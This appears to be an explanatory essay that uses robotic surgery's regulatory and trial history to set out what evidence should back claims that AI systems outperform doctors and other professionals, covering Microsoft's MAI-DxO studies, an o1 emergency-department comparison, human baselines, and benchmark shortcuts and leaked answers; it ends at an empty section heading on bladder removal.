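# What Evidence Should Be Required Before Claiming That an AI System Outperforms Human Professionals

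## Surgical robots, AI systems and the kinds of evidence used to compare them with people

Officials, companies and some scholars now say that artificial intelligence (AI) does parts of a doctor's work better than doctors do. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in September 2026 that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected that such talk diminishes physicians' expertise. A Stanford-Harvard review had already warned that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow tests.

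Robotic surgery is a useful precedent for judging claims that AI systems outperform human professionals. It was also meant to improve on what skilled people could do without it, and it has been in commercial use in the United States since 2000, long enough that the early evidence for it now looks weak.

### How a surgical robot works and how widely surgeons use it

A surgical robot is a machine whose instruments a surgeon controls from a console. The machine cannot do anything to a patient unless a person is directing it, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in its guide *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that it is "not actually a robot".

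Most surgical robots are for keyhole, or laparoscopic, surgery. Without a robot, the surgeon stands over the patient, makes up to four small cuts in the abdomen and works through tubes, one of which contains a miniature camera. With a robot, the surgeon sits at a console a short distance away. A cart beside the patient holds three or four jointed arms, which carry the camera and instruments, and another cart holds supporting equipment such as the light source. Bren (2000), in the FDA's magazine, described the first commercial system. The surgeon grips hand controls, presses foot pedals and watches an image magnified up to 20 times, while the machine turns each hand movement into a movement of the instruments inside the body. A "wrist" near the tip of each tool allows finer motions than a straight instrument does, and the machine removes hand tremor.

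That system was the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical of California. The FDA cleared it on 11 July 2000 for keyhole operations such as gallbladder removal, and a surgeon in Richmond, Virginia, used it to remove a patient's gallbladder the next day.

The use of surgical robots grew quickly. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, put the number of robotic procedures in the United States between 2000 and 2013 at over 1.74 million, with the yearly total rising tenfold from 2006 to 2013. Worldwide, surgeons had operated on more than 20 million people with da Vinci systems by the end of 2025, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). The company counted about 3,153,000 da Vinci procedures in 2025, up from about 2,683,000 in 2024. Intuitive (2026) reported 11,710 systems in place at the end of June 2026,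 12% more than a year earlier, and hospitals took another 546 in the following quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026). These sales and usage figures don't show whether patients do better with robots, since a hospital may also buy one because surgeons like it or because a nearby hospital has one.

### What 510(k) clearance establishes

The da Vinci surgical robot reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Clearance was therefore not a finding that the robot outperformed the older way of operating. Of the devices that need review before sale, 98% take this route and about 2% go through full premarket approval or its humanitarian variant, according to Shapiro (2014) in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*.

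To pass the test set out in the U.S. Code, a new device must have the same intended use as an older one, called the predicate. If the technology is also the same, that is enough. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, and the device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data when it thinks they are necessary, but it may request only the minimum information needed to support a finding of equivalence.

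So the FDA does not consider whether the new device is superior. Its maker has to show only parity, and proving more would not earn any further clearance. The FDA also compares the new device with another device, which means the maker need not test it against the best available treatment or a good surgeon working without the machine.

The da Vinci file, which appears in full in Innolitics' database entry *INTUITIVE SURGICAL ENDOSCOPIC INSTRUMENTS, INTUITIVE SURGICAL ENDOSCOPIC INSTRUMENT CONTROL SYSTEM*, follows this pattern closely. The predicates were other makers' endoscopic instruments and an earlier version of Intuitive's own control system. Intuitive ran a randomised clinical study, which is more than many 510(k) applicants do, but its stated purpose was to demonstrate equivalence. Bren reported that 113 robotic operations had results "comparable" to those of 132 patients who had standard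 keyhole surgery, and that the robotic operations took 40 to 50 minutes longer, partly because the surgeons were new to the machine. Innolitics' *INTUITIVE SURGICAL DA VINCI SURGICAL SYSTEM, MODEL IS2000* shows that the company supplied bench tests and no clinical data for that later model.

The FDA considers robotic surgery safe and effective for certain procedures when trained people use it appropriately. But claiming that surgeons do better with the robot than without it needs evidence that the FDA's 510(k) clearance process does not require.

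### Study designs and statistical terms, with one example

Suppose a hospital group removes gallbladders in two ways, with a new machine and by ordinary keyhole surgery, and wants to know which leaves fewer patients with a serious complication. The complication is the outcome, meaning the result the study counts. Suppose also that the machine makes no difference to the risk, though nobody at the hospitals knows this. With either method, healthy patients have a 4% risk of a complication and frail patients have a 16% risk. All the numbers are invented.

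The group first reviews its records of 1,000 operations of each kind. This is an **observational study**, which compares cases that doctors treated differently in ordinary practice, without random assignment. Because the surgeons were cautious with a new tool, they had used it mostly on their healthier patients.

| | With the machine | Without the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients (4% risk) | 800 patients, 32 complications | 400 patients, 16 complications |
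| Frail patients (16% risk) | 200 patients, 32 complications | 600 patients, 96 complications |
| All patients | 1,000 patients, 64 complications (6.4%) | 1,000 patients, 112 complications (11.2%) |

The machine seems to prevent more than four in ten complications, although it has actually prevented none. This is **confounding**, in which a third factor, here frailty, affects both the choice of treatment and the result. When the confounding comes from the reasons for choosing a treatment, as it does here, researchers call it confounding by indication. The gap disappears when an analyst compares the treatments separately among healthy patients and among frail ones. But this method can only account for differences that were recorded. A surgeon's sense that a patient "doesn't look right" may influence the choice of treatment without ever being written down.

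In a **randomised trial**, the surgeon doesn't choose which patients get the machine. The hospitals assign each of the next 2,000 patients by chance, so each group gets about 600 healthy patients and 400 frail ones. Random assignment also roughly balances the things nobody recorded. Suppose there are 80 complications among the 1,000 patients treated with the machine (8%) and 90 among the 1,000 treated without it (9%).

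Is the machine better by one percentage point? Luck alone could produce a gap of that size, and in this example luck did. A **confidence interval** gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. For a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ patients, the usual approximate 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The estimated difference in complication rates is −1.0 ± 2.4 percentage points. This is consistent with anything from 3.4 fewer patients with complications per hundred to 1.4 more when the machine is used.

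The claim the hospitals can make depends on the question they set beforehand. To claim **superiority**, they need the whole interval to lie on the machine's side of zero, and it does not. To claim **non-inferiority**, they need the interval to exclude any loss larger than a margin, which is the largest loss of performance they would still count as "not worse". The worst plausible loss is 1.4 points, so the machine passes with a margin of two points but fails with a margin of one. The hospitals must fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose it to get the answer they want. "Non-inferior" is a weaker claim than it sounds, since the machine may still be worse by any amount up to the margin.

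A small trial can fail to rule out a large difference in complication rates. Had the trial enrolled 100 patients in each group and seen 8 complications against 9, the confidence interval would run from 8.7 points better to 6.7 points worse. "No significant difference" would be a truthful summary for a press release, but the machine might still nearly double the complication rate. The da Vinci study of 2000 was about this small. If 5% of patients in each group had had complications (a made-up rate, for illustration), the interval would have been about 5.5 points either way, so a finding of "comparable" would not have ruled out a doubling.

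Suppose a surgical robot reduces blood loss by 50 millilitres per operation in every trial, but the complication rate does not change. Blood loss is a **surrogate outcome**, an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that changes in it predict changes in that outcome, and better statistics cannot fix a weak link between the two.

The FDA has cleared surgical robots for types of operation that cancer patients commonly have, such as removal of the prostate or the womb, on the basis of 30 days of follow-up. That is too short to measure what matters to a cancer patient, which is whether the disease comes back and how long the patient lives. Surgeons use the robots on cancer patients even though the FDA states that the effect of robotic surgery on survival and recurrence has not been established, and that it has not authorised any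 such system specifically for preventing or treating cancer.

In medical AI, the usual surrogate for patient outcomes is a test score. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reported that Microsoft's system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, but a correct diagnosis in a simulation does not show that a patient would recover. Such artificial tests are typical. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an account of the Stanford-Harvard review, cited a survey of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half used medical exam-style questions and 5% used real patient data.

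### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The clearest parallel between surgical robots and AI systems is that both were adopted ahead of the evidence. American surgeons had performed well over a million robotic operations by 2013, on machines that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to older tools. The FDA has now cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, by Handler's count, and hundreds of thousands of consumer health applications rely on machine learning. Once a technology is widely used, a randomized trial is harder to run because fewer doctors and patients will agree to random assignment.

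A surgical robot's results also depend on its user, as do an AI tool's when a person acts on its output. The extra 40 to 50 minutes in 2000 were due partly to the surgeons and partly to the machine, and examining the machine could not have shown how much was due to each. The FDA does not supervise or accredit surgeons' training, which it leaves to manufacturers, physicians and hospitals. Handler described studies in which clinicians followed wrong advice from an AI even when they could have caught the error, and made worse decisions than they would have without the AI.

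The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE, but Alemzadeh and colleagues warned that events are underreported and that the data cannot be used to compare complication rates between robotic and other surgery. Underreporting may well be worse for AI systems. Most reports about surgical robots concern malfunctions such as a broken component or a lost image, which people in the operating room can see. An AI system can give a fluent but mistaken diagnosis without any visible malfunction, and the patient may go home before anyone notices the error.

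The analogy's largest limit concerns who makes the decisions. A surgical robot carries out a surgeon's decisions, so trials of robotic surgery compare surgeons who use the robot with surgeons who don't. An AI system may make the decision itself, and the boldest claims are about AI working alone. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that predicted superior autonomous AI would be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. The FDA anticipated this distinction in 2000. Its clearance letter for the da Vinci required a new submission for any design change that would remove the surgeon from the patient's immediate vicinity, because such a change would have a major impact on the device's intended use. Equivalence to an older device is an awkward test for a system that makes decisions a doctor would otherwise make, and in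 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices in much the way that physicians are assessed.

Another difference is that a company can put the same AI model into every hospital on the same day, whereas each da Vinci system needs a surgeon who has learned to use it. A poor surgeon harms only that surgeon's patients. If the model misreads a certain kind of case, it will do so in every hospital, and the errors will not average out across hospitals as the varied mistakes of many doctors partly do. But because the model is the same everywhere, a hospital can learn more from a good study of it at another hospital than from a study of that hospital's surgeons, provided that the patients and the way the model is used are similar.

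Trial results reliably apply to an AI system only while the model stays the same, and often it does not. A hospital knows when it has a new surgical robot, but an update can change an AI system overnight without changing its name. Handler noted that newer systems had already superseded many of the models in the studies under review. The current version may be more capable than an old trial suggests, but it may also do worse at some things the old version did well.

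AI is much easier to test than a surgical robot in one respect, because an AI system and twenty radiologists can all read the same scan. For tasks like this, a fair comparison is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk. A surgeon can remove a patient's gallbladder only once, so two methods of surgery must be tested on different patients, and researchers use random assignment to make the groups comparable. The same difficulty arises in testing how acting on an AI system's answer affects patients, because a patient who receives one treatment cannot also receive the other.

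## What the claim compares: the task, the professionals and the conditions

Nobody can check the sentence "AI outperforms doctors" as it stands, because it leaves open which doctors took part, what they were trying to do and what they could look up while doing it. A complete claim fills in every blank of something like this:

> On [task], in [cases, and how the researchers chose them], [system and version] achieved [result on a stated outcome]. [Which professionals], with [tools and time], achieved [result]. The difference was [size, with a confidence interval].

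The task is what the researchers had the professionals and the AI system do, and it is usually much narrower than the professionals' job. Diagnosing pneumonia, for example, is only part of caring for a patient who has it. The choice of cases also matters, because rare diseases favour whoever has read the most, while common complaints favour someone who has seen thousands of them.

The choice of outcome can reverse the conclusion about whether an AI system outperforms professionals. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Someone could accurately cite part of that result either for or against the models.

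Differences are usually safer to report in percentage points than as ratios. A system that gets 2% of cases right is "twice as accurate" as one that gets 1% right, but both are too inaccurate to use.

A claim should also specify whether the AI worked alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that comparing AI alone with people alone answers a different question from testing how the two perform together, and that AI researchers often treat the first question as the only one worth asking.

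### How Microsoft tested MAI-DxO

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good case for trying out the template because Microsoft has published two rounds of results for it, and the doctors worked under different conditions in each. MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", software that has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the work.

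*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested diagnosis on 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks such cases because they are difficult and instructive. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, whom antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or the AI system then asks questions and orders tests before giving one final diagnosis.

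A language model called the Gatekeeper supplies the facts. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. In pilot runs, many requests were for tests that the published case never mentioned. The Gatekeeper at first replied that these results were unavailable, which showed that the request departed from the published case, so Microsoft had it make up results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

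Another language model, the Judge, compares the final answer with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 means that the core disease is right, a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong, and the patient's treatment would hardly change. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. In-house physicians regraded 112 answers, half from the AI system and half from doctors, and disagreed with the Judge on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. This agreement is reassuring, but the Judge was o3, the same OpenAI model that MAI-DxO ran on in the main results, and a check by physicians outside Microsoft would be more convincing.

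The 21 doctors came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same Gatekeeper the AI system used, but a typed exchange suits a language model better than a doctor used to seeing and touching the patient. They had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent 11.8 minutes on each. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information.

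The doctors got 19.9% of the cases right. MAI-DxO got 79.9% right with slightly cheaper tests ($2,396 a case against the doctors' $2,963), and 85.5% in its most accurate configuration, which was much more expensive. The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, whereas the AI figures cover all 304, but this did not inflate the gap because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

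### Why the margin shrank

The second round appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the 304 journal cases, while generalist doctors scored 36.1%. On 325 records of emergency department admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. One AI system again supplied the facts of each case and another graded the answers.

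The 36.1% belongs to doctors who could consult textbooks and online references. Doctors without them scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Together with the 2025 figures, that gives four comparisons:

| Test | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, no references (2025) | 79.9% | 19.9% | 60 points | 4.0 |
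| Journal cases, no references (2026) | 83.2% | 22% | 61 points | 3.8 |
| Journal cases, with references (2026) | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47 points | 2.3 |
| Emergency records (2026) | 80.3% | 46.8% | 34 points | 1.7 |

When the doctors could not use references, the margin hardly changed between the two rounds, even though Microsoft had by then tried newer models in the system. Letting the doctors look things up cut the margin by 14 points. Moving from journal puzzles to emergency records cut it by nearly 14 more, mostly because the doctors did better. MAI-DxO's score fell by 2.9 points, a difference that chance alone could easily produce with about 300 cases of each kind. These comparisons assume that the groups of doctors were otherwise alike, which is only a roughly safe assumption.

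Microsoft's researchers wrote in 2025 that the company's diagnostic system was four times as accurate as doctors, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported "more than twice as accurate", and Microsoft announced 1.7 times for emergency cases. All three ratios are correct, but a reader who saw only one couldn't tell how much it depended on the conditions of the comparison.

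Nori and colleagues at Microsoft did not let the doctors use references because the journal cases are online, and a doctor with a search engine might have found the answer. They also wanted to measure what doctors can do unaided. But for a claim about medical practice, 36.1% is the better baseline, because a practising doctor can open a textbook, and training has in effect already given a language model the contents of a great many textbooks.

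Even that baseline leaves out specialists. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspected rare cancer to an oncologist, and Nori and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of these cases. They ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a hospital's whole team. The answer depends on what the claim is for. A lone generalist is a sensible comparator for a remote clinic with no specialist within reach. But a claim that AI diagnoses puzzling illnesses better than medicine does requires a comparison with the specialists who normally see those patients, and Microsoft did not test any.

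The "system and version" blank also needs care, because much of a system's accuracy can come from its underlying model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. The 2025 figures show a similar pattern. With a minimal prompt and no orchestrator, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3 78.6%. Adding the unlimited-budget version of MAI-DxO to o3 raised its accuracy only to 81.9%, though it cut the cost of tests by about 40%. A hospital that bought MAI-DxO with a weaker model would not be buying the system that produced the headline result.

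The completed template might read: "In a text simulation of 304 diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal, MAI-DxO named the published diagnosis in 83.2% of cases, and generalist doctors working alone with reference materials did so in 36.1%, a difference of 47 percentage points." A full version would add the underlying model and a confidence interval. The result is still impressive, but it does not show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, because none of the journal's patients was healthy.

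### OpenAI's o1 and the emergency department

Six months before Microsoft's paper, *Science* published another comparison that produced even bolder headlines, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models on several kinds of case, and the models' answers included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time, according to M3 Global Research. The headlines came from one experiment, which used the charts of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department.

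*Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, by the physician Kristen Panthagani in You Can Know Things, describes how the study compared two AI models with two specialists in internal medicine. The researchers randomly selected patients whom the hospital had gone on to admit, and divided each chart into three stages. The triage stage included the patient's age, sex, main complaint, first vital signs and the nurse's note. The next stage added the emergency doctors' notes and test results, and the last added the notes of the team that admitted the patient. At each stage, the models and the specialists each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Another physician read the whole chart to establish the correct diagnosis, and a list counted as correct if it contained that diagnosis or something very close.

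Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported a result of 67% for the AI and 55% for the physicians. According to Panthagani, o1 was slightly ahead at triage and after the emergency doctors' evaluation, but there was no difference at admission.

A gap of 12 points among 76 patients is about nine patients. The AI and the doctors diagnosed the same patients, so the simple formula for two separate groups is too crude, and an analysis that pairs their answers can be more precise. The simple formula would put the 95% interval at roughly 15 points either side of the gap, which includes zero. The bigger problem is that the comparison includes only two physicians. More patients would give a more precise estimate of how o1 compares with those two, but could not show how it compares with physicians in general.

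Panthagani, who was completing a residency in emergency medicine, objected that no emergency doctors took part, so headlines saying that AI had beaten them were false. NPR and TechCrunch changed their headlines. She also pointed out that the internists did worse than the AI at the two stages where emergency doctors normally take the lead, but matched it at the stage internists know best. The internists' specialty may explain this pattern. Another possible explanation is that a chart contains most of the answer by the time of admission, so everyone does well. Giving the same charts to emergency physicians would help show which explanation is right.

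Panthagani also objects to scoring the AI's list of diagnoses by whether it contains the final one. An emergency doctor's main aim at triage is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, so a good list for chest pain may include a heart attack even when heartburn is more likely. Scoring by the final diagnosis penalises that caution, and she would rather count how often the AI misses a deadly condition. She also objects to the task, because o1 read notes that the emergency team had written and did not examine anyone, decide whom to see first or choose the tests.

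The researchers claimed less than the headlines suggested. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, they stressed that the AI worked from text alone, while a clinician also uses images, sounds and a patient's manner. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that the AI would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. His colleague Raj Manrai said that none of them believed the findings supported replacing doctors. The researchers called for forward-looking trials of how the technology affects care. Their study did show that a language model can make good use of the messy notes of a real emergency department, which a test built from tidy exam questions could not have shown.

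### The average professional, the specialist and the best of several attempts

In Microsoft's 2025 study, the average doctor scored 19.9% and the best doctor scored 41%. Using the best doctor as the comparator instead of the average therefore doubles the human score. The AI system, MAI-DxO, beat both, but most comparisons are closer, so the choice of comparator could change the result.

The best of several attempts is an especially demanding comparator. Suppose that each professional solves a task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k professionals solves it is

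1 − (1 − p)^k

If each professional has a 50% chance of success and their attempts are independent, at least one of two will succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of three 87.5%. An AI system that succeeds 70% of the time therefore outperforms the average professional but not the better of two. An AI system's success rate is inflated in the same way if its maker runs it several times and reports only the best run. A fair claim should include the number of attempts on each side, who picked the best attempt and how they picked it, because three doctors who give different answers are only as good as the best of them if somebody can tell which answer is right.

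*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used the demanding version, with the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. It measured how well AI systems design experiments in AI research. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and at least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks without AI assistance. Experts and AI systems had the same computing budget, and the same AI coder carried out their experiments. The main outcome was efficiency, where a score of 2 means that the AI system needed half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same result.

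Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it beat the best expert attempt on this measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models on the seven tasks that both would attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81. Fable 5.1 could therefore have been worse than the experts, and claiming that it outperformed them would have been premature.

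These intervals reflect variation among tasks and among the AI systems' runs, but not the effect of which experts happened to take part, which could matter a good deal with two or three people on a task. The conditions also differed from those of real research, which seldom has the quick, reliable way of scoring progress that came with every task. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, or from just above the expert baseline to well below it. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts always had the scoring method, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with them on equal terms.

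Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader comparison group. It would compare AI systems with the range of human ability in ten areas, including memory, reasoning and attention. The baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. This is reasonable for measuring general intelligence, but it can't support a claim about professionals. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, so an AI system could diagnose disease better than 99% of adults and still do worse than every doctor.

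In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that "human level" depends on which humans the researchers tested, often whoever was easy to recruit. They would rate a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in a thousand can answer sits at level 3. Such a scale would make different tests easier to compare, but it would need good data on people. Romero and colleagues fill the gaps in that data by having a language model estimate how the rest of the world would have done.

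OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, compares pieces of work instead of test scores. An experienced professional produces something the occupation calls for, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and an AI model produces its own version from the same instructions. Other professionals in that occupation then choose between the two. They aren't told which version is the AI's, because knowing could lead them to mark it up or down. The AI is compared with one competent person's work, which is closer to an average professional's than to the best of several.

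The usual GDPval headline figure adds ties to wins, which can mislead. Suppose graders prefer the AI's work in 30 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human's in 30 and can't choose in the other 40. The AI then "matches or beats professionals" 70% of the time, but the professionals match or beat the AI just as often.

### What a sound human baseline needs

Human baselines are often weak. Romero and colleagues list the faults documented by reviews of how AI researchers measure human performance: small or convenient samples of people, different test questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. In one such review, published in 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which population the baseline should represent before recruiting anyone, and then recruit enough people from it. People and models should get the same questions, comparable instructions and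 the same scoring. Researchers should also report the uncertainty in both the human and model scores, and publish enough about the participants and their working conditions for others to judge the comparison.

These are ordinary rules of measurement, but they are expensive to follow. An expert's attempt at a TasteVal task cost $9,123 on average, against $282 for a run by Opus 5.5. A laboratory might therefore run the model six times on every task but pay for only two or three people. As a result, the human results are often less certain than the model's, although readers tend to treat them as a fixed standard.

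### Shortcuts and leaked answers

A comparison can use the right professionals, give everyone the same questions and find a large margin, yet still fail to measure the skill it claims to measure. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mirage* with a test about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on the public practice questions of ReXVQA, the largest set of its kind, with all the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen before, again without the X-rays, the model outscored every leading AI model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

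The model had learned to exploit the wording of the questions and patterns in how the test was put together. Suppose, for illustration, that whenever a question mentions a breathing tube, the right answer is nearly always that the tube is in the correct place. A model can learn this from a few thousand examples and outscore a radiologist who looks at the image and sometimes gets it wrong. That model would be useless in a hospital, where there are no test questions to provide hints. The actual model could also produce explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from those written by people, so reading its reasoning would not have revealed that it relied on these patterns.

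Asadi and colleagues then tested four leading models on six widely used sets of questions about images and video, three of them medical. They divided each model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them, so a model that gets 60% right with the images and 45% without has a ratio of 0.75. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, and the medical tests were among the easiest to answer that way. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, since picking at random among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time. A high ratio makes the test score poor evidence that a model can read images, though it does not prove that the model ignores an image when it has one.

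Before anyone claims that an AI system reads scans better than radiologists, its makers can easily rerun the test without the scans and publish both scores. They should remove the scans without telling the model. Asadi and colleagues found that scores fell markedly when they told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a check done that way would understate how well the model can score without the scans.

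An AI system may also have seen the answers during training, because developers train language models on text from the internet, which often includes published test questions. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a test's name raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned the test's patterns, and perhaps some of its questions, in training.

In 2025, Microsoft guarded against test cases leaking into the training data by holding back the 56 newest journal cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones, which is good evidence that its answers were not memorized. But a model trained a year later may well have been trained on those 56 cases, so each new version needs to be tested on newer ones.

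Keeping the questions secret works for longer, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn have not released their tasks. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for shortcuts like those in the X-ray test. Burnell and colleagues would therefore keep the questions private and have an independent auditor check both the questions and the results.

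## What randomised trials of robotic surgery found

MAI-DxO and o1 were tested against doctors on the records of past patients, so their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. Surgical robots have undergone a more demanding test, the randomised trial. *Laparoscopic versus robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery* (Kawka, Fong and Gall, 2023) covers 45 randomised trials that compared robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery, with 7,364 patients and 13 kinds of operation. The trials averaged about 160 patients each, which is usually enough to detect only large differences.

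Other trials compare robotic surgery with open surgery, in which the surgeon works through one long cut. The results depend heavily on which comparison the researchers chose.

### Prostate removal

In 2010, ten years after the FDA cleared the da Vinci surgical robot, surgeons in Brisbane, Australia, began enrolling patients in the first major randomised comparison of robotic and open prostate removal. *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy* (Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) reported results from the trial, which randomly assigned 326 men to one operation or the other. The men rated their urinary and sexual function, which were among the main outcomes, in questionnaires. After 12 weeks, the robotic group averaged 82.5 for urinary function and the open group 83.8. For sexual function, the averages were 38.9 and 35.0. Neither difference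 was statistically significant.

The two groups were still alike two years after surgery. In a follow-up, Coughlin, Yaxley and colleagues (2018) reported urinary scores of 91.3 (95% interval 89.6 to 93.0) with the robot and 90.9 (89.0 to 92.7) without it. These intervals are narrow enough that the true difference in average urinary function is unlikely to exceed about three points in either direction.

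The cancer results were harder to interpret. At first robotic surgery looked slightly worse, because pathologists found cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue in 15% of the robotic group and 10% of the open group, which can mean that the surgeon left some cancer behind. Two years later it looked better, as blood tests suggested that the cancer had returned in four men (3%) in the robotic group and 13 (9%) in the open group. The researchers had decided in advance to call the two operations equal if the difference was clearly below ten percentage points. The confidence interval extended slightly past that limit, so they could not call them equal, and a separate test found that the robotic group's recurrence rate was significantly lower. Coughlin and colleagues still advised caution, because doctors had not standardised the men's care after surgery and some men had received further cancer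 treatment.

One surgeon did all the robotic operations and another did all the open ones. In BJU International's *It's not about the machine, stupid*, the urologist Declan Murphy noted that the open surgeon had done over 1,500 such operations before the trial, while the robotic surgeon had done 200. Murphy thought this difference in experience alone could explain why the robot showed no advantage in function. A colleague of his concluded instead that the robot had let a much less experienced surgeon match an expert. The trial cannot show which of them is right, because random assignment balanced the patients but could not balance the skills of only two surgeons.

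*Perioperative, Oncological, and Functional Outcomes* (Nahas, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer trial in Brazil, which randomised 342 men and used several experienced surgeons. The main outcome was complications within 90 days, which affected 11.1% of men after robotic surgery and 17.3% after open surgery. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 14 points in the robot's favour to one point against it. According to *Comparison of perioperative and oncological outcomes between two different surgical procedures* (Koie, Nakane and Iinuma, 2025), the trial had enough men to detect a gap of about ten points, so it could easily have missed a real gap of six.

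Bladder control, a secondary outcome, differed much more between the groups than it had in Brisbane. After 18 months, 95.4% of the robotic group and 78.8% of the open group were continent. It isn't clear why the two trials' results differ. The surgeons were different, and Nahas and colleagues grouped the men by the operation they actually had, which can reintroduce some of the bias that random assignment removes. Overall quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups.

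The largest of these prostate trials, LAP-01, compared the robot with keyhole surgery. Stolzenburg, Holze and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic-assisted Versus Laparoscopic Surgery*, randomised 782 men at four German hospitals and did not tell them which operation they had received until three months later. A man who knows that a robot was involved may expect to do better, which could affect how he rates his own recovery. Most German patients prefer robotic surgery, so to make recruitment easier the researchers assigned three men to the robot for every one assigned to keyhole surgery.

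At three months, 54% of the robotic group and 46% of the keyhole group were continent, a difference of 8.7 points (95% interval 0.1 to 17). *Robotic-assisted Versus Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy* (Stolzenburg, Holze and colleagues, 2022) reported that the gap was no longer significant by 12 months, although men whose nerves the surgeon had spared still had better sexual function after robotic surgery. The robot may not account for all of the early gain, because surgeons used a continuous stitch to rejoin the urinary tract in 98% of robotic operations and only 6% of keyhole ones. If the stitch made the difference, keyhole surgeons might get some of the benefit by using it too.

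### Bladder removal

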